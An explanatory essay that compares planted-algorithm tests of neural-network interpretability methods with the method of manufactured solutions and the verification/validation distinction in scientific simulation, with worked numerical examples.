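# What planted-solution testing in scientific computing teaches about validating interpretability methods

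## Why are interpretability methods tested on networks with known algorithms?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, based on examining the numbers inside them. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the algorithm that those weights carry out, so researchers use interpretability methods to try to recover all or part of it.

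A common way to test an interpretability method is to run it on a network whose algorithm the tester already knows, because the tester put it there. Scientists who write simulation code have used the same kind of test for decades and have terms for what passing it establishes.

### What a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers: 768 of them in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in that model, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position:

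new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information between positions. At the last word of a sentence, a head assigns a weight to each word so far and copies information from those words in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

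Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that, apart from a rescaling step, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. A researcher can therefore separate the sum into its parts and examine what a single head contributed. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input.

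### What an interpretability method gives back

One kind of output is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that the researcher says carries out a particular task. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that signal to turn the final heads, called name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

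Other methods return a set of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" therefore works as a gender direction, and how far a vector extends along it measures the feature. The usual tool for finding many such directions is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of them. But Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed firmly to none, so anyone scoring a method on the features it finds has to pick a definition first.

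Features are hard to find partly because a network may have more of them than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles, but a network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

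The overlap can cause measurement errors. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along an absent neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31. A small threshold removes that error. But if two features are present at strength 1 and their directions lie on either side of a third, the absent feature in the middle reads 0.62 and the two present features read 0.19 each, so a simple measurement picks out the wrong feature. Superposition therefore works well only if such combinations are rare. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, because although it predicts single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, other causes can produce such neurons too.

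Some newer interpretability methods produce descriptions in plain words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and fed the difference back into the model. The rhyme changed to match about half the time. The same description also mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

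### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its signal with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs (mean ablation), or the value from some other input (resampling). Wang and colleagues avoided zero because later components may depend on a signal's usual level, so deleting it could break more than intended. They used averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. For a head that outputs a name, this average preserves the information that a name is present but erases which name it is.

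"Interpretability in the Wild" describes an experiment that knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. The model's preference for the correct name was expected to collapse, but it fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally did little of this work, took it over. Someone relying on that experiment alone would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

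To measure the faithfulness of a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how closely the remaining network reproduces the full network's output. In the full GPT-2 small, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. With only the circuit intact, the margin was 0.46 smaller, so Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

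That figure depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks ablation down into six choices, including the replacement value and whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and shows that no two of the earlier studies it compares made all six in the same way. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits for a task in which GPT-2-style prompts should be completed with a later year than the one given. It counts how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score was less accurate on fresh prompts, meaning that it produced a later year less often. This happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. The study also used resampling to measure accuracy, which favours resampling in this comparison, but the difference is large enough that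 the choice of ablation can decide which circuit a researcher publishes.

### The missing answer sheet

Even if the faithfulness score were beyond dispute, a perfectly faithful circuit could still be the wrong explanation, or only half of the right one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that contains two identical circuits running in parallel and produces the answer if either one does. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, so a researcher who finds one and looks only at its score has no reason to search for the other. Something similar happened in their own work. A circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the fuller circuit was off by 0.46, so judging by faithfulness alone would favor the less complete account.

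In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many different explanations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and each could be consistently interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. Most of these tens of thousands of explanations contradict one another about which neuron computes what. A toy network with spare capacity may exaggerate the problem, since the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several functions at once. But nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large model to check how many explanations fit it.

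Interpretability methods can also find structure that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses detected responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result for BERT, an early transformer, with random weights and no training. A simple classifier that read the network's activations could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with some success, probably because the words of a review leave traces in the activations whatever the weights are. A researcher who took this as evidence that the network computes sentiment would be wrong, and could not discover the mistake from the classifier's output.

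In all these cases, nobody knows what the correct explanation is for a naturally trained network, one trained only on its task with no internal algorithm imposed. Anyone can catch the invented white jacket by rereading the couplet, but there is no comparable text for checking a claim about what the model was computing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot directly check whether an explanation is accurate because it does not know what an activation encodes. It instead scores explanations by how well the second model can rebuild the activation from them, which is a different property from accuracy.

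A stricter checking procedure doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that we would want to see such a procedure separate true circuits from false ones before trusting it, but that the true circuits are unknown for the models people care about.

### Planting the answer

The usual remedy is a planted test, in which the tester builds a known answer into an object. This answer, called the ground truth, is what the method should recover or reproduce, and the tester scores the method's output against it. For example, if a tester builds a network in which one head is the only component that marks repeated names, a method that returns a different head has failed, however sensible its explanation sounds. Researchers build such networks in several ways. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that writes a transformer's weights from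 a human-readable program, and Gupta and colleagues train transformers under extra constraints that force them to use a chosen circuit.

Computational scientists face a related problem whenever they write a program to simulate something. Take heat flowing along a metal rod. The textbook equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature at position x and time t, and α expresses how readily the metal conducts heat. In effect, each point warms or cools towards the average of its neighbours. A program cannot handle infinitely many points, so it divides the rod into a finite grid and advances time in small steps. Its prediction can then go wrong in different places, and the field has a separate name for the check on each.

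*Code verification* means showing that the program solves its stated equations correctly. If a programmer has doubled α, the simulated rod will heat up too fast, and comparing the result with an exact solution will expose the mistake. If there is no convenient exact solution, the tester can manufacture one by choosing a temperature function and then adding a heat source to the equation so that the function solves it exactly.

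*Solution verification* means estimating the numerical error of a particular calculation whose exact answer is unknown. An engineer who has simulated the rod with 20 grid points can repeat the run with 40 and then 80, and estimate the remaining error from how much the answer changes each time.

*Validation* means showing, by comparison with observation, that the model describes its target well enough for a stated use. In this example, that requires putting thermometers on a real rod. If the rod loses heat through its sides and the equation has no term for that loss, a program that solves the equation perfectly will still predict the wrong temperatures. Roy's encyclopedia article *Verification* makes the same distinction between verification, which compares a simulation with the true result of the mathematical model, and validation, which compares the model with experiment.

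A planted test most resembles code verification, because in both the tester knows the exact answer beforehand. But a heat-flow program that passes is then used to solve the equation it was written for, while an interpretability method that passes is used on a trained network whose algorithm no one chose or has seen. It is therefore unclear what success on a planted algorithm implies about the method's results on a trained network.

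## What does a manufactured solution prove about a simulation code?

To check that a program solves its equations correctly, a tester needs a problem with a known exact answer. Complicated equations have few such problems, and those tend to be too simple to make good tests. For example, the equations of fluid flow have an exact solution for a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which slides. In that solution, velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, points out that the diffusion term, which represents viscosity, is then zero because it depends on the second derivative of velocity. A program could get viscosity badly wrong and still match the solution.

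In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester picks a function first, then alters the equation so that the function solves it. Roache and Steinberg published the first systematic account of the method for complicated equations in 1984. They had about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, generated by algebra software, that they could not have checked by reading. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, recalls that acceptance was slow and that even senior researchers misunderstood the idea. Many specialists now regard the method as the gold standard for this kind of testing.

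### Working backwards from the answer

Roache's own example uses the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at position x and time t. The middle term, advection, represents the fluid carrying its own velocity along as it moves. The last term, diffusion, smooths out differences in velocity, and α sets the strength of the diffusion.

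The tester now chooses a function, more or less freely. Roache chooses

U(t, x) = A + sin(x − Ct)

which is a sine wave travelling at speed C on top of a steady flow A. This function does not solve the Burgers equation. To find out how far off it is, the tester substitutes it into the left-hand side. Writing B for x − Ct, the derivatives are

∂U/∂t = −C cos B

∂U/∂x = cos B

∂²U/∂x² = −sin B

and substituting them leaves

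Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B

If U were a solution, Q would be zero everywhere. Since it isn't, the tester adds Q to the right-hand side as a source term and has the program solve

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = Q

U solves this new equation exactly. Q represents an outside push on the fluid that is just strong enough at every point to keep the wave in shape. With A = 2, C = 1 and α = 0.1, the push is 1 where B = 0 and 0.1 where B = π/2.

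The program receives Q, the starting velocities and the conditions at the two ends, and it has to calculate everything else with the same routines it would use on a real problem. Because it isn't given U as the answer, the procedure isn't circular, although Roache admits that it sounds that way.

The tester also uses U to set the conditions at the ends. If the region runs from x = 0 to x = 1, the tester can fix either the velocity at the right-hand end to A + sin(1 − Ct) or the slope there to cos(1 − Ct). The exact answer is U either way, so one manufactured solution can test several boundary routines. It can also test several programs. Roache puts the same U through a Burgers-like equation with an extra term for turbulence, which gives him a longer Q and an exact solution for that equation too. He then returns to the original Burgers equation with the function sin(t)·eˣ, which doesn't resemble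 a plausible flow but works just as well.

For realistic equations Q can be very long, so testers usually have algebra software do the differentiation and write the result directly as program code. This can introduce errors, so a failed test can mean that the mistake is in the test rather than in the simulation code. Roache describes a study by Bond and colleagues in which the software wrote constants with fewer digits than the rest of the program used, which corrupted the first round of results. He also quotes a reviewer, William Rider, who finds source terms difficult to derive and prone to error. Roache accepts that the method is a burden but thinks the traditional tests are more error-prone.

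### Measuring how fast the error shrinks

Even a correct program will not reproduce U exactly, because it works on a finite grid. The tester therefore needs to know how much error to expect from a correct program. Theory is better at predicting how fast this error shrinks as the grid is refined than how large it is on any one grid.

Take the heated rod again. The program estimates the second derivative of temperature at a grid point from that point and its two neighbours:

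(T_left − 2T + T_right) / Δx²

where Δx is the grid spacing. Expanding the neighbouring temperatures as Taylor series shows that this expression equals the true second derivative plus Δx²/12 times the fourth derivative, plus smaller terms. If the tester halves the spacing, the error falls to about a quarter. In general, a method's error shrinks in proportion to the spacing raised to some power p, which is its order of accuracy. This formula has order 2.

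Roy shows how to measure the order from a program's output. If the error E on a grid with spacing h is roughly g·hᵖ for some constant g, then dividing the error on a coarse grid by the error on a fine one cancels g and leaves rᵖ, where r is the ratio of the two spacings. Taking logarithms gives

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln(r)

This is the observed order of accuracy, and the tester compares it with the order that theory predicts. The table below shows invented errors for three programs that should all be second order.

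| Grid spacing | Correct program | Program with a first-order mistake | Program with α doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.054 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0021 | 0.051 |
| 0.025 | 0.00025 | 0.00098 | 0.05025 |
| Observed order | 2.00, then 2.00 | 1.25, then 1.10 | 0.08, then 0.02 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of four each time, and ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

In the program with the first-order mistake, some step has an error proportional to the grid spacing. For instance, the programmer might have used a cruder formula at one end of the grid. As the grid gets finer, the second-order part of the error shrinks faster than the first-order part, so the observed order approaches 1. On the coarsest grid, this program's error is only a quarter larger than the correct program's, so a tester who ran only that grid might well have accepted it. A tester who checked only whether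 the error shrinks would also have accepted it. Roy, following a book by Knupp and Salari, therefore ranks the order of accuracy as the most rigorous criterion, above convergence alone, the size of the error and an expert's opinion of the output.

The program with α doubled converges to the exact solution of a different equation, so its distance from U levels off near 0.05, and further refinement won't remove it.

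According to Roache, people new to the technique often doubt that it can detect subtle mistakes, while those who still dislike it after seeing examples usually object that it is too sensitive. In some problems, using a first-order formula at a single boundary point hardly changes the size of the error but reduces the entire solution to first-order accuracy.

A program with no coding mistakes can still show the wrong order. The formula for p assumes grids fine enough for the leading part of the error to dominate. Many programs also solve their equations by repeated approximation, and stopping too early leaves an error that doesn't come from the grid. Roy advises keeping this error, and the rounding error, at least 100 times smaller than the error under study. The simplest way of advancing the rod's temperature is only first order in time, so the tester has to quarter the time step whenever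 they halve the spacing. Otherwise, the measured order will drift towards 1 even if the program is correct.

A manufactured solution can reveal errors in the theory as well as in the code. Pautz (2001), as summarised by Roache, tested a program that simulates radiation passing through matter. The test exposed mistakes in the input routines and in the treatment of some boundary data. It also gave an observed order of accuracy of 2 for some quantities where earlier one-dimensional analysis had suggested 3, which Roache takes as a finding about how the numerical method behaves in more dimensions.

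### Why one unrealistic function can be enough

No one needs to simulate Roache's sine wave with its specially chosen source term, so it may seem odd that a code's success on it is evidence about how well the code simulates air flowing over a wing.

It is evidence because the program applies the same instructions to every flow it calculates. Suppose a programmer has mistyped two coefficients, so that the program really solves

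∂u/∂t + a u ∂u/∂x − b ∂²u/∂x² = Q

when a should be 1 and b should be α. Substituting U into this equation leaves a mismatch of

(a − 1)(A + sin B) cos B + (b − α) sin B

The two parts have different shapes, so they cannot cancel at every point. The mismatch is zero everywhere only if a = 1 and b = α. A program that converges to U must therefore have both coefficients right, and they will still be right when it calculates another flow. This holds whether or not U is realistic.

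It depends on U having enough structure. Suppose the tester had chosen U = A + x. The slope is 1, the second derivative is zero, and the source term is Q = A + x. The mismatch is then (a − 1)(A + x), which doesn't contain b, so a program with twice the right diffusion coefficient passes. The usual difference formulas are exact for a straight line, so apart from rounding, the program's error would be zero even on the coarsest grid.

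A manufactured solution has to exercise every term in the equation, and it is easy to miss one. In two dimensions, for example, a tester might add a complicated function of time, another of x and another of y. Roache notes that the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y of any such sum is zero, so the test would miss a mistake in a term containing that derivative.

A term can also be present but too small for the test to catch a mistake in it. If α is 0.000001, doubling it leaves a mismatch of at most a millionth, far below the errors in the table. The tester would have to halve the grid spacing about four more times to see the mistake, which in three dimensions means 4,096 times as many grid points. Roache therefore recommends functions that make the terms roughly equal in size, though he considers a tenfold difference harmless. For fluid programs, Roy recommends a Reynolds number (the ratio of advection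 to viscous diffusion) near 1. Engineering flows often have Reynolds numbers in the millions, so a realistic solution can easily be a worse test than an invented one.

Roache complains that some early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-flow programs broke this rule. The vendors had compared their programs with textbook solutions such as flow through a straight channel, flow between sliding plates, and flow above a plate that suddenly starts to move. In these flows the velocity doesn't change along the direction of flow, so the advection terms are zero and the comparisons could not have revealed a mistake in how the programmers coded them. Roache thinks the problem persists, and cites a 2015 lecture in which Roy concluded that users generally should not assume that a commercial, open-source or government program has been through proper code verification.

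Large programs also have many optional features, and a test covers only those that the tester switches on. Knupp and Ober (2008), in *A Code Verification Checklist*, suggest keeping a table with a row for each feature that an application needs and a column for each test the program has passed. An empty row marks a feature that no passed test covers. They grade each feature from 0 to 3, according to how strict its tests are and how much of the feature they cover. The program gets the lowest grade of any feature, so one untested feature brings it down to 0.

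Features also interact, so testers may have to check combinations of them. Roache imagines a program with 100 combinations that cannot be tested separately. Testing each with ten simplified textbook solutions would take 1,000 grid-refinement studies. Replacing the ten with one manufactured solution that exercises every term would reduce this to 100.

Some researchers have had good reasons to make their solutions realistic anyway. Bueler and colleagues (2007) built a realistic one for a model of flowing glacial ice, at a time when many glaciologists distrusted both the models and the tests. It also helped them interpret the disputed "spokes" of temperature that several groups had found in simulated ice. Roache calls realism "mere window dressing" for code verification but considers it useful for solution verification. Researchers can use manufactured solutions to tune and compare methods of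 estimating numerical error, provided the solutions are realistic, because a method that works on one kind of flow may fail on another. Like these error-estimating methods, interpretability methods have to infer something unknown, so realism matters in their planted tests even though it doesn't in code verification.

### Testing the test with planted mistakes

The argument about mismatched coefficients covers two simple typing errors. Real programs contain stranger mistakes, and planting some is the direct way to find out whether the method detects them.

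*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) describes a blind test that Salari and Knupp ran at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. Salari had written and verified a fluid-flow program that handled flows that change over time and both compressible and incompressible fluids. Knupp deliberately introduced mistakes into it. Salari, who did not know what Knupp had changed, then tested the program with manufactured solutions.

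Roache reports the results of the 21 cases that Knupp and Salari studied. One case was a placebo, in which Knupp had changed nothing. Ten contained mistakes that would affect the accuracy of the solution, and Salari detected all ten. He also found several less serious mistakes. As the theory had predicted, the tests missed several mistakes of the type Roache calls formal, which do not change the order of convergence. Some cases involved something other than the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results afterwards.

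Catching all ten mistakes is a good result from a small sample. A method that missed one such mistake in five would still have an 11% chance of catching all ten. Knupp chose the mistakes, and they may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident. A single placebo can't establish how often the method raises a false alarm. The stronger reason to trust the method is the mathematical argument for why a mistake should change the observed order. The blind tests show that this argument holds up in a large, working program, including its predictions about what the method will miss.

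Roache thinks verification of a program, for a given set of options, can end once the program has passed on a solution that exercises every term. After that, he considers it nearly pointless to check the program against simpler problems. He compares verification to proving a theorem, after which the work is done. But he prefers to call the result a "convincing demonstration" rather than a mathematical proof. The standard theorem on when numerical methods converge applies only to linear equations, and even the Burgers equation is nonlinear. A tester also sees only three or four grids and has to assume that the trend continues on finer ones. Roache argues that demanding more than a convincing demonstration would make it impossible to use simulations for any practical decision.

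### Mistakes that the method cannot detect

Some mistakes only make a program slower. If an error in a solving routine makes the program take 1,000 iterations to reach an answer it should have reached in 100, the answer is still right and the observed order doesn't change. Roache leaves such mistakes out of code verification because they affect efficiency, not accuracy.

Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan warn in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* that manufactured solutions do not identify mistakes of the same order as the numerical method. Suppose a program includes a small artificial smoothing term, proportional to the square of the grid spacing, to keep the calculation stable. If the programmer makes the term too strong, the errors might be 0.02, 0.005 and 0.00125 instead of 0.004, 0.001 and 0.00025. These errors are five times too large on every grid, but they still fall by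 a factor of four each time the grid spacing is halved, so the observed order is exactly 2.

The effect of this mistake would disappear on an infinitely fine grid. On a real grid, an engineer would need about 2.2 times as many points in each direction to compensate, or roughly 11 times as many in total in three dimensions. The claim that the method catches every mistake affecting accuracy is therefore true only if "accuracy" means approaching the right answer at the right rate as the grid is refined. In *Rigorous Code Verification*, Krueger and his co-authors argue that the tester also has to check the local truncation error, the error that the grid introduces into the equation at each point. For the rod, this would mean confirming the factor of 1/12 as well as the power of Δx.

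Smooth manufactured solutions also leave parts of some programs untested. A program for supersonic flow has special routines for shock waves, where pressure and velocity jump abruptly, and a manufactured solution such as a sine wave may never trigger them. Researchers have built manufactured solutions with jumps, but these need extra care. It is simpler to test the shock routines separately on problems with known shocks. The tester must then assume that the routines will behave the same way when combined with the rest of the program, and Roache acknowledges that this assumption makes the verification harder to justify to reviewers and regulators.

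Other errors come from choices made in setting up the simulation, and a finer grid does not reduce them. To simulate the air around a wing, an engineer has to cut off the surrounding air at some distance and decide what happens at the edge. If the edge is too close to the wing, the answer will be wrong on any grid. Testing with a manufactured solution does not reveal this error, because the solution supplies the exact values at the edge wherever the engineer puts it. Roache recommends moving the edge and seeing how much the results change.

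The method also cannot detect wrong physics. Roache describes tests of shock-wave programs at about twenty times the speed of sound, where an approximate mathematical solution becomes very accurate. The programs may treat air as a perfect gas, although real air doesn't behave like one at such speeds. The test is still valid because the program and the solution use the same perfect-gas equations, but for the same reason it can't reveal that those equations are wrong for real air.

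A manufactured solution also cannot reveal that the equation for a heated rod leaves out the heat lost through its sides. The tester derives the source term from that equation, so the test omits the loss too, and the program passes with an observed order of 2. Most specialists therefore treat validation as separate from verification, although some philosophers and scientists dispute that the two can be separated.

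## Why do physicists separate verification from validation, and when does the separation fail?

Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, summarizes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations", phrases he takes from earlier writers. He considers verification and validation as distinct as mathematics and physics.

Separating verification from validation helps engineers work out what to fix. Roache's example is dynamic stall, the sudden loss of lift on a wing whose angle is changing quickly. Air compression affects dynamic stall at surprisingly low speeds, so a program that treats air as incompressible may disagree with experiments. Its developers could search the code for months without finding a mistake, because the program solves its equations correctly and the user chose the wrong program for that flow. Roache concludes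 that people can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations, not a code as such.

He also wants engineers to finish verifying a code before they compare it with experiments, although validation matters most to them. Experiments have errors too, and results can differ between wind tunnels, or between two runs in the same tunnel. Roy adds that verification should end with an estimate of the numerical uncertainty, which the engineer can take into account when judging the prediction. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, explains that the main danger of validating first is that numerical errors might compensate for errors in the choice of equations, and the simulation would then match the data for the wrong reason.

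### How two errors can cancel

Consider a wave that a steady flow carries along a channel at speed c while viscosity ν flattens it:

∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

A simple program estimates the slope ∂u/∂x at each grid point from that point and its upstream neighbour:

(u − u_upstream) / Δx

Programmers call this first-order upwind differencing, and they like it because it avoids the false ripples that more accurate formulas can produce. A Taylor expansion shows that it equals the true slope minus Δx/2 times the second derivative, plus smaller terms. Stepping forward in time adds a similar error, Δt/2 times ∂²u/∂t². For a wave moving at speed c, ∂²u/∂t² is close to c² ∂²u/∂x², so both errors are multiples of ∂²u/∂x². Collecting them gives the equation that the program in effect solves:

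∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = (ν + ν_num) ∂²u/∂x²

ν_num = (c Δx / 2)(1 − c Δt/Δx)

The ratio c Δt/Δx is the Courant number, the fraction of a grid interval that the flow crosses in one time step. To a good approximation, the numerical error acts as extra viscosity. With c = 1, Δx = 0.01 and a Courant number of 0.5, this error adds 0.0025. If the engineer sets the physical viscosity to 0.001, the program behaves as though it were 0.0035.

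Now suppose the equation is wrong too. The engineer has left out small eddies in the real channel, which damp the wave as much as an extra 0.0025 of viscosity would. With the eddies, a sine wave one unit long shrinks to 50% of its original height after 5 units of time. The table shows the program's predictions on three grids, with the Courant number fixed at 0.5.

| Grid spacing | Numerical viscosity | Total viscosity | Wave height at time 5 |
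|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 50.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.00225 | 64.1% |
| 0.0025 | 0.000625 | 0.001625 | 72.6% |
| Exact solution of the equation | 0 | 0.001 | 82.1% |

An engineer who ran only the coarsest grid would see an almost perfect match with the measurement, even though the equation leaves out most of the damping and the program's numerical viscosity is two and a half times the physical viscosity. If the flow speed doubled, with the same grid and Courant number, the numerical viscosity would double to 0.005 and the predicted height would fall to 31%. The real wave would still be at 50%, assuming the eddies damped it as before.

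Code verification would not expose the problem, because the program has no coding mistake. It uses a first-order method and its error shrinks at a first-order rate, so it passes. This is why Roache insists that using a verified code is not enough, and complains that buyers of commercial software often expect not to have to check each calculation if the code is good.

Solution verification does help. Roy describes Richardson extrapolation, which estimates the remaining error by dividing the difference between the two finest runs by rᵖ − 1, where r is the ratio of the grid spacings and p is the order of accuracy. Here r = 2 and p = 1, so the estimated error equals the difference, roughly 8 percentage points. Adding it to the finest result gives about 81%, close to the exact 82.1%. Roache would multiply the error estimate by a safety factor of 1.25 for a careful study with three or more grids,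 which gives a range of 62% to 83%. The order measured from these three runs is only 0.74, a sign that the grids are still rather coarse. Using that value for p widens the range to between 57% and 88%.

Both ranges exclude the measured 50%. Because the engineer did the numerical work first, they now know that the equation itself lacks damping. If they had used only the two finest grids, Roache's recommended safety factor of 3 would have given a range of 47% to 98%, and they could not have ruled out a correct equation.

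Roache repeats a joke that this method always gives an answer, but the same one whatever the Reynolds number. In the wave example, cutting the physical viscosity from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the total viscosity on the coarsest grid only from 0.0035 to 0.0026.

### Errors that a finer grid does not remove

Richardson extrapolation worked because refining the grid removed the numerical error without changing the equation. But refinement doesn't remove the error from every approximation. For example, it doesn't reduce the error from simulating only a limited region of air around a wing. Roache points to airfoil data in which this error shrinks in proportion to 1/l, where l is the distance from the wing to the edge of the region, so moving the edge outward works much like refining a grid.

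He finds the classification harder when a program applies a special formula at the edge of the simulated region. Some programs assume that the flow far from the wing looks like the flow around a single vortex. A program may apply this formula without error and so pass verification, but that doesn't show how well the vortex approximates the endless air beyond the edge. Checking this doesn't require a wind tunnel, because the reference is a mathematical problem with the edge infinitely far away.

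Engineers sometimes replace the full equations of fluid flow with a simplified version that they can solve with less computation by marching downstream, and then compare the results with those of a program that solves the full equations. If both programs have passed code verification, agreement between them shows that the simplification is acceptable for those flows, but not that the full equations, which include an approximate treatment of turbulence, match a real flow. Roache suggests calling this comparison "justification" to distinguish it from validation.

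In these cases the engineer can still tell a mathematical question from a physical one. The two-part scheme just needs another category, though turbulence is a harder problem for it.

### When the numerical error is the turbulence model

Turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and the smallest are usually far too small for the grid to resolve. In large-eddy simulation, researchers calculate the large eddies directly and add an "eddy viscosity" to account for the energy that the small ones remove. In the best-known version, this viscosity is proportional to the square of the grid spacing. If the flow is otherwise the same, halving the spacing cuts the viscosity to a quarter, which changes the equation being solved.

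Researchers can avoid this by fixing the size below which an eddy counts as small before they refine the grid. The equation then stays the same, so the usual tests apply. The converged answer may describe the real flow less well because, as Roache warns, researchers who use too fine a grid count the effect of some eddies twice, once in the flow they calculate and once in the turbulence model. But that is a flaw in the model's physics, and they will still know how accurately they have solved the equation.

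Implicit large-eddy simulation removes that option. Researchers leave out the eddy viscosity and choose a numerical method whose own error drains energy from the smallest eddies on the grid about as fast as the eddies too small for the grid would. In the channel, this would mean deliberately keeping the 0.0025 of numerical viscosity, because the real eddies supply that much damping. Practitioners rely on the error of more sophisticated methods, because first-order upwinding would also flatten the large eddies.

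If a program's turbulence model weakens as the grid is refined, a tester can still run a manufactured solution through the program and confirm that the error shrinks at the expected rate, which is useful evidence against coding mistakes. But the turbulence model's effect shrinks along with the error, so the test reveals little about how the model behaves on the coarse grid that researchers actually use. Solution verification is harder still. Refining the grid changes the answer partly because the grid resolves more eddies and partly because the turbulence model becomes weaker, and comparing the answers doesn't show how much of the change comes from each.

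In principle, researchers can check the implicit method against a separate solution of the full equations of fluid flow. For small, slow flows, they can compute that solution on a grid fine enough to resolve every eddy and measure the implicit method's errors against it. Such a grid would take far too much computation for a whole aircraft, so they compare the implicit simulation with physical measurements instead. They are then using observations to decide whether the numerical error is acceptable, which verification was supposed to settle beforehand.

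### Climate components tuned on one grid

Climate models face the same difficulty with clouds, which are often much smaller than a grid box. Eric Winsberg's *Computer Simulations in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that modellers replace such processes with simpler rules containing adjustable parameters. For example, average humidity over a box of 100 square kilometres does not precisely determine average cloudiness, but cloudiness tends to rise with humidity, so a modeller can link the two. Modern rules for clouds are more elaborate but use a similar idea.

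An invented example shows why such a rule may suit only one grid. Suppose modellers let cloud cover rise linearly from zero at 80% average humidity to 100% at full humidity. A box at 85% humidity then has 25% cloud cover, which agrees with observations. They now divide the box into four smaller ones with humidities of 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%. The average is still 85%, and in reality only the saturated quarter has any cloud. But the rule gives the smaller boxes cloud cover of 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%, or 37.5% overall. The finer grid makes the cloud cover less accurate, and the modellers will have to tune the rule again.

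If modellers choose a parameter by comparing the whole simulation with observations, its value may also compensate for numerical errors elsewhere. For example, if an engineer raised the viscosity in the channel until the simulated wave matched the observed one, the viscosity needed would depend on the grid.

Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, discuss Johannes Lenhard's argument that such parameters make separation impossible. A model cannot produce results until its parameters have values, so someone has to choose them before verification, and sensible choices depend on data. Jebeile and Ardourel reply that once modellers have chosen the values, they can verify the finished model and then validate it, using different evidence for each. That works for the channel, where the engineer can hold the tuned viscosity fixed and refine the grid, but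 less well for the cloud rule, because refining the grid changes the conditions the modellers tuned it for.

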